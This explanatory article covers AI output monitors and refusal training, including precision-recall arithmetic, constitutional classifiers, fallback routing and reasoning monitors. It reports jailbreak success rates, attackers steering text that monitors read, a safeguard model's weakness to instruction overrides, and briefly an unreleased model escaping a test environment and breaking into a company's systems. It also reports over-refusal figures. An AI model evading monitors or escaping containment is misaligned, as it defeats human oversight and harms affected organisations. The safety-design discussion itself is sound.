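# Reasoning models as output monitors: pairing a model that refuses with a second model that blocks harmful answers

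## What an output monitor does and why a model that refuses is given one

An output monitor is software, usually an AI model, that inspects what a chatbot or other AI system writes and can block a harmful answer before it reaches the user. Developers add one to a model whose training already makes it refuse many harmful requests. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon, or with breaking into a company's network, then has to get past both the model's refusal and the monitor.

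The policy model is the model that answers the user. It learns in training to decline harmful requests, and this behaviour is called its refusal policy. The monitor has its own training and instructions, and the user never talks to it.

### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make a certain virus grow better in the laboratory. Many virologists have good reason to ask this, but someone planning an attack might ask it too. The prompt goes to the policy model, in some systems after a quick check. The policy model can decline, answer in general terms or answer in full. For research that could serve either purpose, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes training models to answer in general terms, with an explanation that an expert can use but without the detailed steps that a novice would need.

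A language model generates text a word or part of a word at a time, and it generates refusals the same way, without a separate mechanism for refusing. Training makes a refusal very likely after certain kinds of prompt but can't make it certain, and the model may give the full answer to a prompt unlike anything in its training data.

The output monitor reads the model's answer during the writing or just after it, and in many systems it also reads the preceding conversation. It then produces a score, such as a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the text is to break the developer's content policy. If the developer has set the threshold at 0.8, the system blocks an answer that scores 0.93 but lets through one that scores 0.3, and the user never learns that the answer was checked. A reasoning monitor writes out an argument about how the content policy applies to the text before it gives a verdict.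 In OpenAI's biology safeguards, a block also triggers an automated review, and human reviewers join in when the case needs them.

When the policy model refuses, the monitor has nothing harmful to catch, so it is useful only when the policy model gives a harmful answer. Those answers tend to come from more unusual or more skilfully written prompts. A monitor that does well on plain harmful questions may therefore do worse on the prompts it is needed for.

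### Counting the monitor's errors

The following record is for a monitor that checked 100,000 exchanges, 100 of which contained a harmful answer. The numbers are invented, but the proportions are plausible for a service where few people attempt misuse.

| | Flagged | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

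Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 999 of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here only 90 of 1,089, or about 8%. The flag rate is the share of all cases that the monitor flags, here 1.1%, and it determines how many flagged cases the developer has to handle.

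Precision is so low because harmful answers are so rare. If *p* is the share of exchanges that are harmful, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

In the table, *p* is 0.001. On a test set in which one exchange in ten is harmful, the same monitor's precision rises to 91%. Developers often include many harmful examples in test sets because they need enough of them to measure recall. Precision measured on such a set is much higher than precision in production.

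Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the developer raises it until the monitor flags only 100 harmless exchanges, recall might fall to 70%. Precision would rise to 41% (70 of 170), but 30 harmful answers would get through instead of 10. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the harmful answers contain.

### How a model learns to refuse, and where this fails

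For years, developers taught models to refuse by example. People or an AI model judged answers against written guidelines, and the model being trained learned from those judgments. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) identifies two weaknesses in this method. The model never sees the guidelines, so it has to infer them from many labelled examples, and it misplaces the boundary between what to answer and what to refuse. It also has to respond immediately, so it can't reason through a borderline request first.

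Deliberative alignment is OpenAI's remedy, built for its o-series of reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. It puts the text of the safety rules into the training itself:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data at all.
2. It gives a reasoning model a large set of safety-related prompts, each with the relevant rules inserted into its instructions, and collects the chains of thought and answers. With the rules in front of it, the model produces chains of thought that refer to them.
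3. A scoring model, which also has the rules, grades this material, and OpenAI filters out the poor examples.
4. OpenAI deletes the rules from the instructions and fine-tunes the model on what is left. The model learns to recall and apply rules that are no longer in the prompt.
5. In a last stage of reinforcement learning, the model answers further prompts and the scoring model rewards the answers that follow the rules.

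Nobody has to write or label the example answers by hand. In a sample that OpenAI published, a user wants a payment method that the police can't trace. In its chain of thought, o1, an early o-series model, works out the user's intent and goes through the policy on facilitating wrongdoing, then refuses in one line.

OpenAI found that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at withholding harmful answers and also more willing to answer harmless questions. But later reasoning models still produced some unsafe output. In the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), the safety report OpenAI published with those models, o3 avoided unsafe output on 92% of a deliberately difficult set of prompts and o4-mini on 90%. Both scored 82% on threatening hate speech. Ordinary traffic is much easier, so the 8% failure rate doesn't estimate how often o3 fails in daily use, but people trying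 to misuse a model don't send ordinary traffic. OpenAI could not simply have made o3 refuse more often, because the model already refused 16% of harmless requests in a test on sensitive subjects.

Jailbreaks are ways of prompting that get a system to produce what its safeguards should stop, and a refusal policy's score against them depends heavily on who chose the attacks and when. The same card reports that o3 withstood every jailbreak in a set collected from human testers and 97% of those in an academic benchmark, all of them known attacks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a Claude model with refusal training and no classifiers around it. The models and the attacks differ, so the two results don't rank the companies.

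Researchers are still working out why models that reason over the rules continue to fail. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, a 2026 paper, attributes unsafe behaviour to the base model, meaning the model before safety training. If that is right, refusal training leaves the tendency towards unsafe behaviour in place, and some prompts will still trigger it.

### What a separate layer adds

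Retraining the policy model after each failure can disturb its other uses, because the same network also writes code, drafts letters and answers medical questions. Refusal behaviour also changes between versions even when nobody wants it to. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes from the system card that OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of its GPT-6.2 models for high-risk requests after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks weaken.

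A monitor is easier to change than the policy model. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. To change what is allowed, Anthropic can rewrite the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the policy model. Keeping the monitor separate also lets a company sell one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of a single model. Fable, the one for general use, has additional safeguards for fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

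A monitor can also specialise in one type of harm, whereas a refusal policy has to cover every subject, from self-harm to malware. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company runs several classifiers in parallel, most of them specially prompted or fine-tuned versions of Claude, and each is meant to detect one type of harm. This lets a developer set a low threshold for biological weapons, where a single miss could be disastrous, and a higher one for spam.

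A model that refuses at the start of a reply has to predict whether answering would do harm. The monitor can judge the answer itself, which helps because an innocent-looking question can draw out dangerous detail and an alarming one can lead to harmless textbook material. The monitor also doesn't have to do what the user wants, whereas the policy model is trained to be helpful. This gives the monitor only partial protection from manipulation, because an attacker who can steer the policy model has some control over the text the monitor reads.

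A recent case shows how one safeguard can make up for a failure in another. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested several configurations of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early variant with the system-level biology classifiers switched off rarely refused requests from a benchmark on evading screening, although earlier OpenAI models had refused in the same condition. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused throughout, so the classifiers very probably made the difference. Anyone who tested only the finished product would therefore have missed the problem. OpenAI learned of it because SecureBio could test the model without the classifiers. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task.

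### What it costs

Anthropic reported that its first Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but raised computing costs by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, so a service with ten million harmless queries a day would refuse 38,000 more of them. Anthropic's later system adds only about 1% to computing costs, mainly because a check that needs very little compute handles most of the traffic.

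Delay is harder to express in one number because it depends on when the monitor runs. If the monitor checks only complete answers, the user has to wait for the whole answer before seeing any of it. If it checks the text while the policy model is still writing, it may have to cut off an answer that the user can already partly see.

Developers also have to maintain the monitor's own rules, training data, thresholds and tests. They have to keep its rules consistent with the refusal policy, or the model will start answers that the monitor then blocks. People also have to review what the monitor flags. OpenAI wrote in June 2025 that it had used its early deployments to "work out the kinks in our human review workflows". Scale makes all of this harder. Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, while using little extra computing power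 and rarely interfering with legitimate use.

### From moderation filters to layered systems

Output monitors grew out of content moderation. Moderation classifiers are small models that score text for categories such as hate, sexual content or self-harm. AI developers used them to screen what users typed and to clean training data. Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, was a language model fine-tuned to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe based on a written list of hazards. Developers could adapt it by editing the list.

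Constitutional Classifiers followed in January 2025 with a narrower target, the universal jailbreak, which is a single way of prompting that works on most or all harmful questions in a field. Anthropic considers these jailbreaks the greatest danger because an attacker with a long project needs many answers. Anthropic offered rewards to anyone who could break the system, and participants found one universal jailbreak.

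In spring 2025, OpenAI began using a reasoning model as a monitor, first with GPT-4o's image generation. In April it placed a similar monitor on o3 and o4-mini to block answers on biological and chemical threats, and in a replay of unsafe conversations collected by testers, the monitor's recall was 98.7%. Neither model had reached "High", the capability level at which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rulebook for severe risks, requires such safeguards, so the company gained practice with them early. Three months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry and activated the safeguards for that level, according to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*.

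When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, classifiers began deciding which model a user gets. They check prompts for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, the building of cutting-edge AI, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), according to *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the launch. A flagged biology question goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz found the range of questions that trigger this "sometimes comically" broad.

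OpenAI now reports more layers of protection than the original pair of a model that refuses and an output monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) places the models at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, above High, and at High in biology and chemistry. Its safeguards chapter covers safety training, resistance to jailbreaks, real-time safeguards, distillation and security controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published a day later, lists blocking safeguards and monitoring alongside alignment training and sandboxing, which confines a model to a closed environment. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI said it had trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and added monitoring that can halt suspicious activity. In OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and needlessly refused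 fewer harmless ones.

Anthropic chooses the safeguards around a model according to what the model can do. Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards because its underlying model is among the company's most capable. Claude Sonnet 5 is much weaker than Mythos 5 at cyber tasks, and Anthropic gave it safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which are also well short of Mythos 5 at those tasks.

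## Deciding what to block and how many harmless answers to lose

Before training an output monitor, a developer has to write down what counts as harmful and decide how many harmless answers it is willing to block in order to miss fewer harmful ones. The written definition affects which of the monitor's decisions count as errors. If it covers all of virology, then blocking the answer to a vaccine researcher's harmless question counts as correct.

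### How a written rule becomes a classifier

A constitution here is a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. (Anthropic also uses the word for a separate document that describes Claude's values.) A classifier trained from a constitution is trained only on examples generated from the rules. Like a model with the older kind of refusal training, it has to infer the boundary between what to allow and what to block from examples.

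Exceptions need particular care. A rule against growing dangerous pathogens would also cover makers of live vaccines, who have to grow the pathogen they vaccinate against. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) adds the case of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. If a constitution has no exception for work like this, the training set will contain few harmless examples that resemble it, and the classifier will probably flag anything that sounds similar.

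Developers can also start from known misuse. For the cyber classifiers on Fable 5.1, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then added attacks generated by automated red teamers, which are programs that act as attackers. Anthropic gave extra weight to long tasks, in which the model works through many steps with tools, because they make widespread abuse possible.

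### Anthropic's four categories of cyber work

In summer 2026 Anthropic published the scheme that its cyber classifiers for Fable 5 should follow. Much security work is dual use (it can help attackers as well as defenders), so the scheme sorts activities by how much they help each.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data out of a network | Block everything |
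| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
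| Benign use | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any block is probably an error |

Security teams regularly practise evading detection and moving data out of a network to test their own defences. Anthropic prohibits both activities anyway, because they can cause great harm and are often part of real attacks. Whether high-risk dual-use work is legitimate or criminal depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, and a classifier that reads only the conversation can't verify either.

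Which vulnerability-finding answers to block depends on what other developers' models can do. Fable 5 was meant to find flaws that widely available models could also find, because defenders gain from fixing them, but not flaws that usually take a top expert to find. That boundary moves as other models improve, so a rule like this needs regular revision even if the developer's view of harm stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a famous flaw in widely used software. A jailbroken model that discovered it in December 2021 would have given attackers something new, but a model that finds it today doesn't, because every scanner detects it.

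The scheme also excludes fraud without malware, cheating in games and solving CAPTCHAs from the classifiers' scope. Anthropic handles some of these with separate classifiers and doesn't consider others harmful.

### OpenAI's three levels for biology

For ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, OpenAI sorted biological content into red, yellow and green. Teran describes the levels in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Red covers direct requests for help developing biological weapons, which have no legitimate purpose, and the system blocks them at once. Yellow covers requests for information that could be dangerous but also has scientific uses. These requests get careful review and usually a general answer. Green covers basic scientific explanations, which the system can usually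 give in full.

A researcher with a yellow question therefore gets a general answer without the detail. On Fable 5, a researcher with a dual-use biology question gets a full answer from a less capable model. A general answer from a strong model may be enough for someone choosing between two methods, but someone who needs a working protocol may do better with the weaker model, if its own safeguards allow the request.

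OpenAI based its levels on a study of how an attack would unfold. Working with outside experts, it concluded that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of repeated questions. Teran explains that OpenAI therefore concentrated on the steps where AI help would matter most and on signs of prolonged malicious use, rather than trying to block every question that might be dangerous. This makes failing to block a single harmful answer less serious, as long as someone notices the pattern in time.

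### The safety margin

Every classifier makes mistakes near its boundary, so if a developer puts the boundary exactly where harmful content begins, some harmful requests will be allowed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how to address this by moving the boundary into harmless territory and deliberately blocking a safety margin of requests that are probably innocent. With a wide margin, a request has to look clearly safe to get through.

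The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A weak jailbreak gets answers only to requests in the margin, which are probably harmless, and an attacker needs a stronger one to get anything dangerous. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic judged that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then was of this minor kind.

How wide the margin should be depends on the cost of each error. Let *q* be the probability that an answer is harmful, *H* the cost of releasing a harmful answer and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Releasing the answer has an expected cost of *qH*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*B*. Blocking is cheaper when

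*q* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If a harmful answer is 10,000 times as bad as a needless block, the developer should block any answer with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. Nearly all the answers it blocks close to that threshold will be harmless. The developer first has to check how often answers with a given classifier score are harmful, because the score is not automatically a probability. Nobody can put a reliable figure on *H* for a biological weapon, so in practice the developer has to use judgment.

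The formula still explains some design choices. A more capable model can give more dangerous help, which raises *H* and justifies a wider margin. Falling back to an older model lowers *B*, because the user still gets an answer. Anthropic argued at Fable 5's launch that an answer from its older model Opus 4.8 was "a far better experience than an outright refusal". Fallback therefore makes a wide margin easier to defend, but only to the extent that the older model can do what the user asked.

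### Why most flags are false when misuse is rare

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 10 are harmful, and its monitor flags 0.05% of them, or 500 exchanges. Even if the monitor catches all 10 harmful exchanges, its precision is only 2%. In general, precision can't exceed the share of harmful exchanges divided by the flag rate. To reach 50% precision, this monitor could flag at most 20 exchanges, and if it flagged 20, it would have to catch all 10 harmful ones.

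The next table compares three thresholds for such a service. The numbers are invented, but returns usually diminish in this way.

| Flagged per million | Harmful answers caught, of 10 | Harmless answers blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 44 | 12% |
| 500 | 9 | 491 | 1.8% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 4,990 | 0.2% |

Raising the number of flagged answers from 50 to 500 catches three more harmful answers and blocks 447 more harmless ones, or 149 for each additional harmful answer caught. Raising it to 5,000 catches the last harmful answer and blocks another 4,499 harmless ones.

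Automatic blocking can be acceptable even when precision is low. At 500 flags per million exchanges, the monitor blocks about one harmless exchange in 2,000. The user can rephrase the question or take it to another model, so each error does little harm.

A mistaken account ban harms the user much more than a mistakenly blocked answer. If the developer closed an account after every flag, and each flag came from a different account, at least 49 of every 50 people banned would have done nothing wrong. Heavy users would be at particular risk. If false flags were spread at random, someone with 1,000 harmless exchanges would have a 39% chance of at least one false flag.

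Requiring several flags before a ban makes it less likely that someone is banned by chance. If false flags were random, the same heavy user would have only about a 1 in 6,000 chance of getting five or more. But they are more common among people whose ordinary work sounds dangerous, and a virologist may get more than five in a morning. To make a ban fair, someone has to read the flagged exchanges or find out who the user is first. Teran reports that OpenAI can suspend accounts or, in extreme cases, contact law enforcement. If an attack takes weeks of questions, reviewers have some time to tell a research project from a weapons project.

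### Fable 5 and the block on biology

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with an unusually wide safety margin for blocking. Its earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough, partly because well-resourced groups might want help with risky research and partly because the model had become better at real laboratory problems. In one test, the underlying model predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. It did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained it for the task. This skill is needed for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

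Anthropic therefore sent nearly all biology questions to Opus 4.8. At launch it said that its safeguards, including those for cybersecurity and distillation, triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. A biologist would trigger them constantly, though, while someone who only drafts contracts would rarely do so. Outside tests also found that the safeguards triggered mostly in certain fields. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, most of them science questions.

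Most of the people affected were probably harmless. If close to 5% of sessions had a fallback, and one session in a thousand involved real misuse, then at least 49 of every 50 sessions with a fallback belonged to legitimate users.

Some of the blocked questions were elementary. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch and getting an answer from the weaker model. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 was answering the question normally.

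At launch, Anthropic had also planned to make Fable 5's answers about building cutting-edge AI worse without telling users. After an outcry from researchers, described in Understanding AI, it switched to a visible fallback within about a day. A visible fallback also helps the developer find errors, because users can't report a block they don't know about.

False alarms on coding requests increased before they fell. After a report of a bypass in June, Anthropic added a classifier that it expected to flag more harmless requests during routine programming.

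The improvement for biology came on 7 August. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to include detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data from the revised constitution, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally flagged harmful content and dual-use research. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. People could now ask about lab results and symptoms or study biology with far fewer interruptions, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

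Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company also kept some safety margin, so a few very low-risk questions would still trigger the classifier.

The August announcement applies the 85% reduction to all biology fallbacks, whereas Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both can be true if elementary questions made up most of the earlier fallbacks. Neither includes a figure for recall, so readers can't tell from the published results how many more harmful requests, if any, the new classifier lets through. The reduction suggests that much of the original loss of harmless answers came from imprecise rules and training data, which Anthropic was able to correct in about two months.

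Anthropic defended the broad launch by saying the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. This is a good argument when applied to people outside biology, since they got the model earlier. Biologists lost little compared with a delay, because they would have been using an Opus model anyway, though they did have to put up with a product that changed models in the middle of their work.

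By September 2026, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* listed biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. Anthropic charges users for biology requests that it blocks before any output, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards, but doesn't charge for cyber requests blocked at the same point. The biology rate is presumably low because Anthropic's own rule is to block dual-use research, so those blocks don't count as false positives. If so, when a drug developer's innocent question about molecular design is blocked, the false-positive rate doesn't rise, and the developer may still have to pay for the request.

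### The margin on Fable 5.1

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with the same biology safeguards. For cybersecurity, Anthropic kept a wide margin because the model was more capable, but made the classifiers more precise. They produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, though they were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

According to Anthropic, users of its programming tool Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session than with Fable 5's earlier safeguards. Part of this reduction came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code. Looking for them in compiled programs is still blocked, because attackers often have only the compiled version. Requests that would have counted as correct blocks in June are now allowed, so the 60% doesn't measure how much better the classifier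 became at applying a fixed rule.

In a more direct test, Anthropic sampled cyber-related sessions from real traffic on two older models and had a language model pick out those that were purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. In another test, Sonnet 5's lighter safeguards did not catch every attempt to find flaws in compiled programs. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top of Anthropic's scale for recall on harmful cyber requests, so that result can't show whether a somewhat narrower safety margin would have worked just as well.

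With the production classifiers switched off, the policy model, Fable 5.1, refused none of the harmless prompts in a test of sensitive subjects through Anthropic's API, and 0.34% of them on the company's website. The prompts covered 16 policy areas and weren't a sample of cyber or biology work, but the result still suggests that the harmless answers lost in those two fields are lost mainly to the classifiers, and that training the model to refuse less would hardly reduce the losses.

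The losses also show up in ordinary programming. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of agentic coding tasks, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes the 5.1-point gap to cyber safeguards that fired on tasks with no cyber content. When they fired, Opus 4.8 completed the task instead, so the gap measures what users lose by getting a weaker model. It would presumably have been larger if the system had refused.

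The current model, Fable 5.2, came out in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* still warns that many cyber and biology queries go to less capable models when the safeguards flag them.

### What legitimate users object to

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that AI researchers objected to the rerouting of biological and chemical questions as soon as Fable 5 launched, even though Anthropic was presenting the model as a tool for drug discovery. Developers concede much of this criticism. Besides Anthropic's admission about professional research, OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" with beneficial aims.

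Security engineers object mainly to lost time. In *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco's security research group, Bianco (2026) argues that each refusal sends an analyst back to doing the work by hand, possibly during an attack. Bianco's main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to do the forensic work, and the company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, a model with openly available weights. Bianco doesn't specify whether the refusal came from the model's training or from a separate classifier, so the case is stronger evidence against overcautious safeguards in general than against output monitors.

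An engineer who writes as ./techtipsy describes being blocked by safeguards in *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026). Claude Code found a security flaw in the engineer's own product that needed a one-line fix, and the safeguards then stopped the work. Anthropic's published categories list fixing known flaws as benign, so this looks like a false positive. The engineer also wanted to know whether published attack code could be adapted to work against their company's services. Writing exploits is high-risk dual use, which Anthropic intends to block on general-access models, so a more accurate classifier would have solved only the first problem.

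Both writers argue that attackers escape these restrictions because they can use open models that don't refuse. This argument is stronger against blocks on routine security work than against blocks on the most advanced exploits. If an open model can do the same harm, blocking the request hinders defenders and protects nobody. Anthropic accepted that reasoning when it allowed Fable 5 to find flaws that other models could find. But a block does keep a capability from attackers, at least for a while, when no open model has it. Bianco believes open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, while Anthropic maintained in June that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws more effectively than any other model.

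### Access for verified users

The developers' main reply is to loosen the safeguards for people whose identity and work they have checked. Verification helps because a penetration tester and a criminal may type the same words, but only the tester can show an employer and a client's permission. In terms of the formula above, a request from a verified laboratory is less likely to be harmful, and a needless block does more damage because it interrupts real work.

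When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic let the small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that protect critical software, use Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. It later added routes that more organisations could apply for. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access in October, so that security teams can apply for the one that suits their work. Anthropic also acknowledges in the announcement that the safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work". For biologists, Anthropic developed the Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. Anthropic said in September that this programme adapts the biology safeguards to professional research and leaves all the others, including the cyber safeguards, in place.

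OpenAI's programme for life scientists is open to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI looks at their governance and safety arrangements before it grants them a less restricted service.

Verification also has drawbacks. ./techtipsy objects to handing over an identity document, waiting several business days and giving up exemptions from data retention without any guarantee of approval. Anthropic has partly addressed the data complaint. *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets 30 days of retention as the default, but eligible members of the cyber programme can keep existing zero-retention agreements. Anthropic is also introducing a system that runs safety monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Neither measure removes the wait or the identity check.

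Programmes like these suit institutions better than individuals. A large laboratory has a biosafety office to fill in the forms, while a lone engineer with an urgent flaw to fix may give up. The engineer behind ./techtipsy didn't wait for approval and used GLM 5.3, an open model hosted in the EU, to confirm and fix the flaw. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends that developers match access controls to each tool's risk, and that the platforms hosting these tools keep access equitable. On that principle, a developer would reserve identity checks for the most dangerous capabilities and keep improving the classifier for everyone else.

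## Choosing the monitor: should the second model reason before it judges?

Once a developer has written the rules, it has to choose a model to apply them. A direct classifier reads the exchange and scores it immediately, while a reasoning monitor first writes a few hundred tokens about how the policy applies. On the standard tests, reasoning helps monitors little or not at all, although many researchers expected it to help because it helps language models with mathematics and programming. Reasoning can also make a monitor worse when the developer can tolerate only a few false alarms. The better argument for a reasoning monitor is that it can apply a policy that someone has just rewritten.

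### How each kind of monitor gets its rule

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how developers usually build a direct classifier. People label thousands of examples according to a policy, and the classifier learns to reproduce the labels without being given the policy itself. If the policy changes, the developer has to collect new labels and retrain the classifier. This is partly why Anthropic's repair of Fable 5's biology classifier took several weeks.

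The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI released with open weights in October 2025, take a written policy and the content to judge each time they run. They reason about how the policy applies to the content and then give a verdict. A developer changes the rule by editing the policy. A games forum and a review site can use the same model, the first with a policy on cheating and the second with one on fake reviews.

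OpenAI built them as an open version of Safety Reasoner, its internal monitor. It trained Safety Reasoner by reinforcement learning on labelling tasks, rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments. When OpenAI launches a model, it often starts with a strict policy and loosens it as it learns how people use the product. A trained classifier would need retraining after each change.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model received several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if the model gave the right label under every policy.

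| Model size | Correct, ordinary gpt-oss | Correct, gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Larger (120b) | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| Smaller (20b) | 32.1% | 43.6% |

Safety Reasoner did best, with 52.2%, while gpt-5-thinking, one of OpenAI's general reasoning models, got 43.2%. These scores understate how accurate the models are on each policy. A model that independently got each of ten policies right 92.5% of the time would get all ten right only 46% of the time. The gain over the ordinary gpt-oss models is large, and it comes from training in how to apply policies, since the ordinary models reason too.

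OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, so a dedicated classifier may be worth training for complex risks. OpenAI also says the reasoning takes too much time and computing power to run on everything, so it uses smaller classifiers to select what Safety Reasoner checks.

A developer can read the reasoning to see why the monitor flagged something, but shouldn't trust it completely. OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material, including rules that aren't in the policy. The gpt-oss-safeguard models can also be easier to manipulate than the gpt-oss models they are based on. In a chat test where a user tried to override the system's instructions, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b resisted 51% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 64%. OpenAI doesn't recommend the safeguard models for chat, and the test didn't involve classifying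 content, but the result may still be relevant because a monitor has to read text that an attacker has influenced.

### GuardReasoner and the case for reasoning

Most studies of monitors report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The invented monitor from the first section has an F1 of about 90% on a test set where one exchange in ten is harmful. On traffic where one exchange in a thousand is harmful, its F1 is only 15%, because its precision is much lower there. F1 is therefore useful for comparing monitors on the same test set, but not for predicting how well a monitor will do in production.

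The best-known reasoning monitor in the research literature is GuardReasoner. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, trained it in four steps:

1. They took four public datasets with human labels and gave GPT-4o each prompt and answer together with the correct labels. GPT-4o wrote the steps of reasoning that lead to those labels. This produced about 127,000 examples with 460,000 steps.
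2. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to write the reasoning and then the verdict.
3. They ran the trained models several times on each example and kept the examples that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. These are likely to lie close to the boundary between harmful and harmless.
4. They trained the model to prefer its correct attempts to its incorrect ones, and gave more weight to examples it got wrong more often.

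GuardReasoner tests its models on 13 benchmarks covering three tasks: detecting harmful prompts, detecting harmful answers and recognising refusals. The largest model had an average F1 of 84.1. Llama Guard 3, a direct classifier built on the same base model, had 63.3, and GPT-4o had 78.6 when prompted to reason first.

GPT-4o did worse partly because of its safety training. It refused to judge 37% of the examples, apparently because they contained harmful material, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 46%. Liu and colleagues counted each refusal as a verdict of "harmful" or "refused". A developer who uses a general chatbot as a monitor may run into the same problem.

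Prompting alone gave mixed results. Asking the model to reason before its verdict raised GPT-4o's average F1 from 73.7 to 78.6, but GPT-4's only from 79.6 to 79.9.

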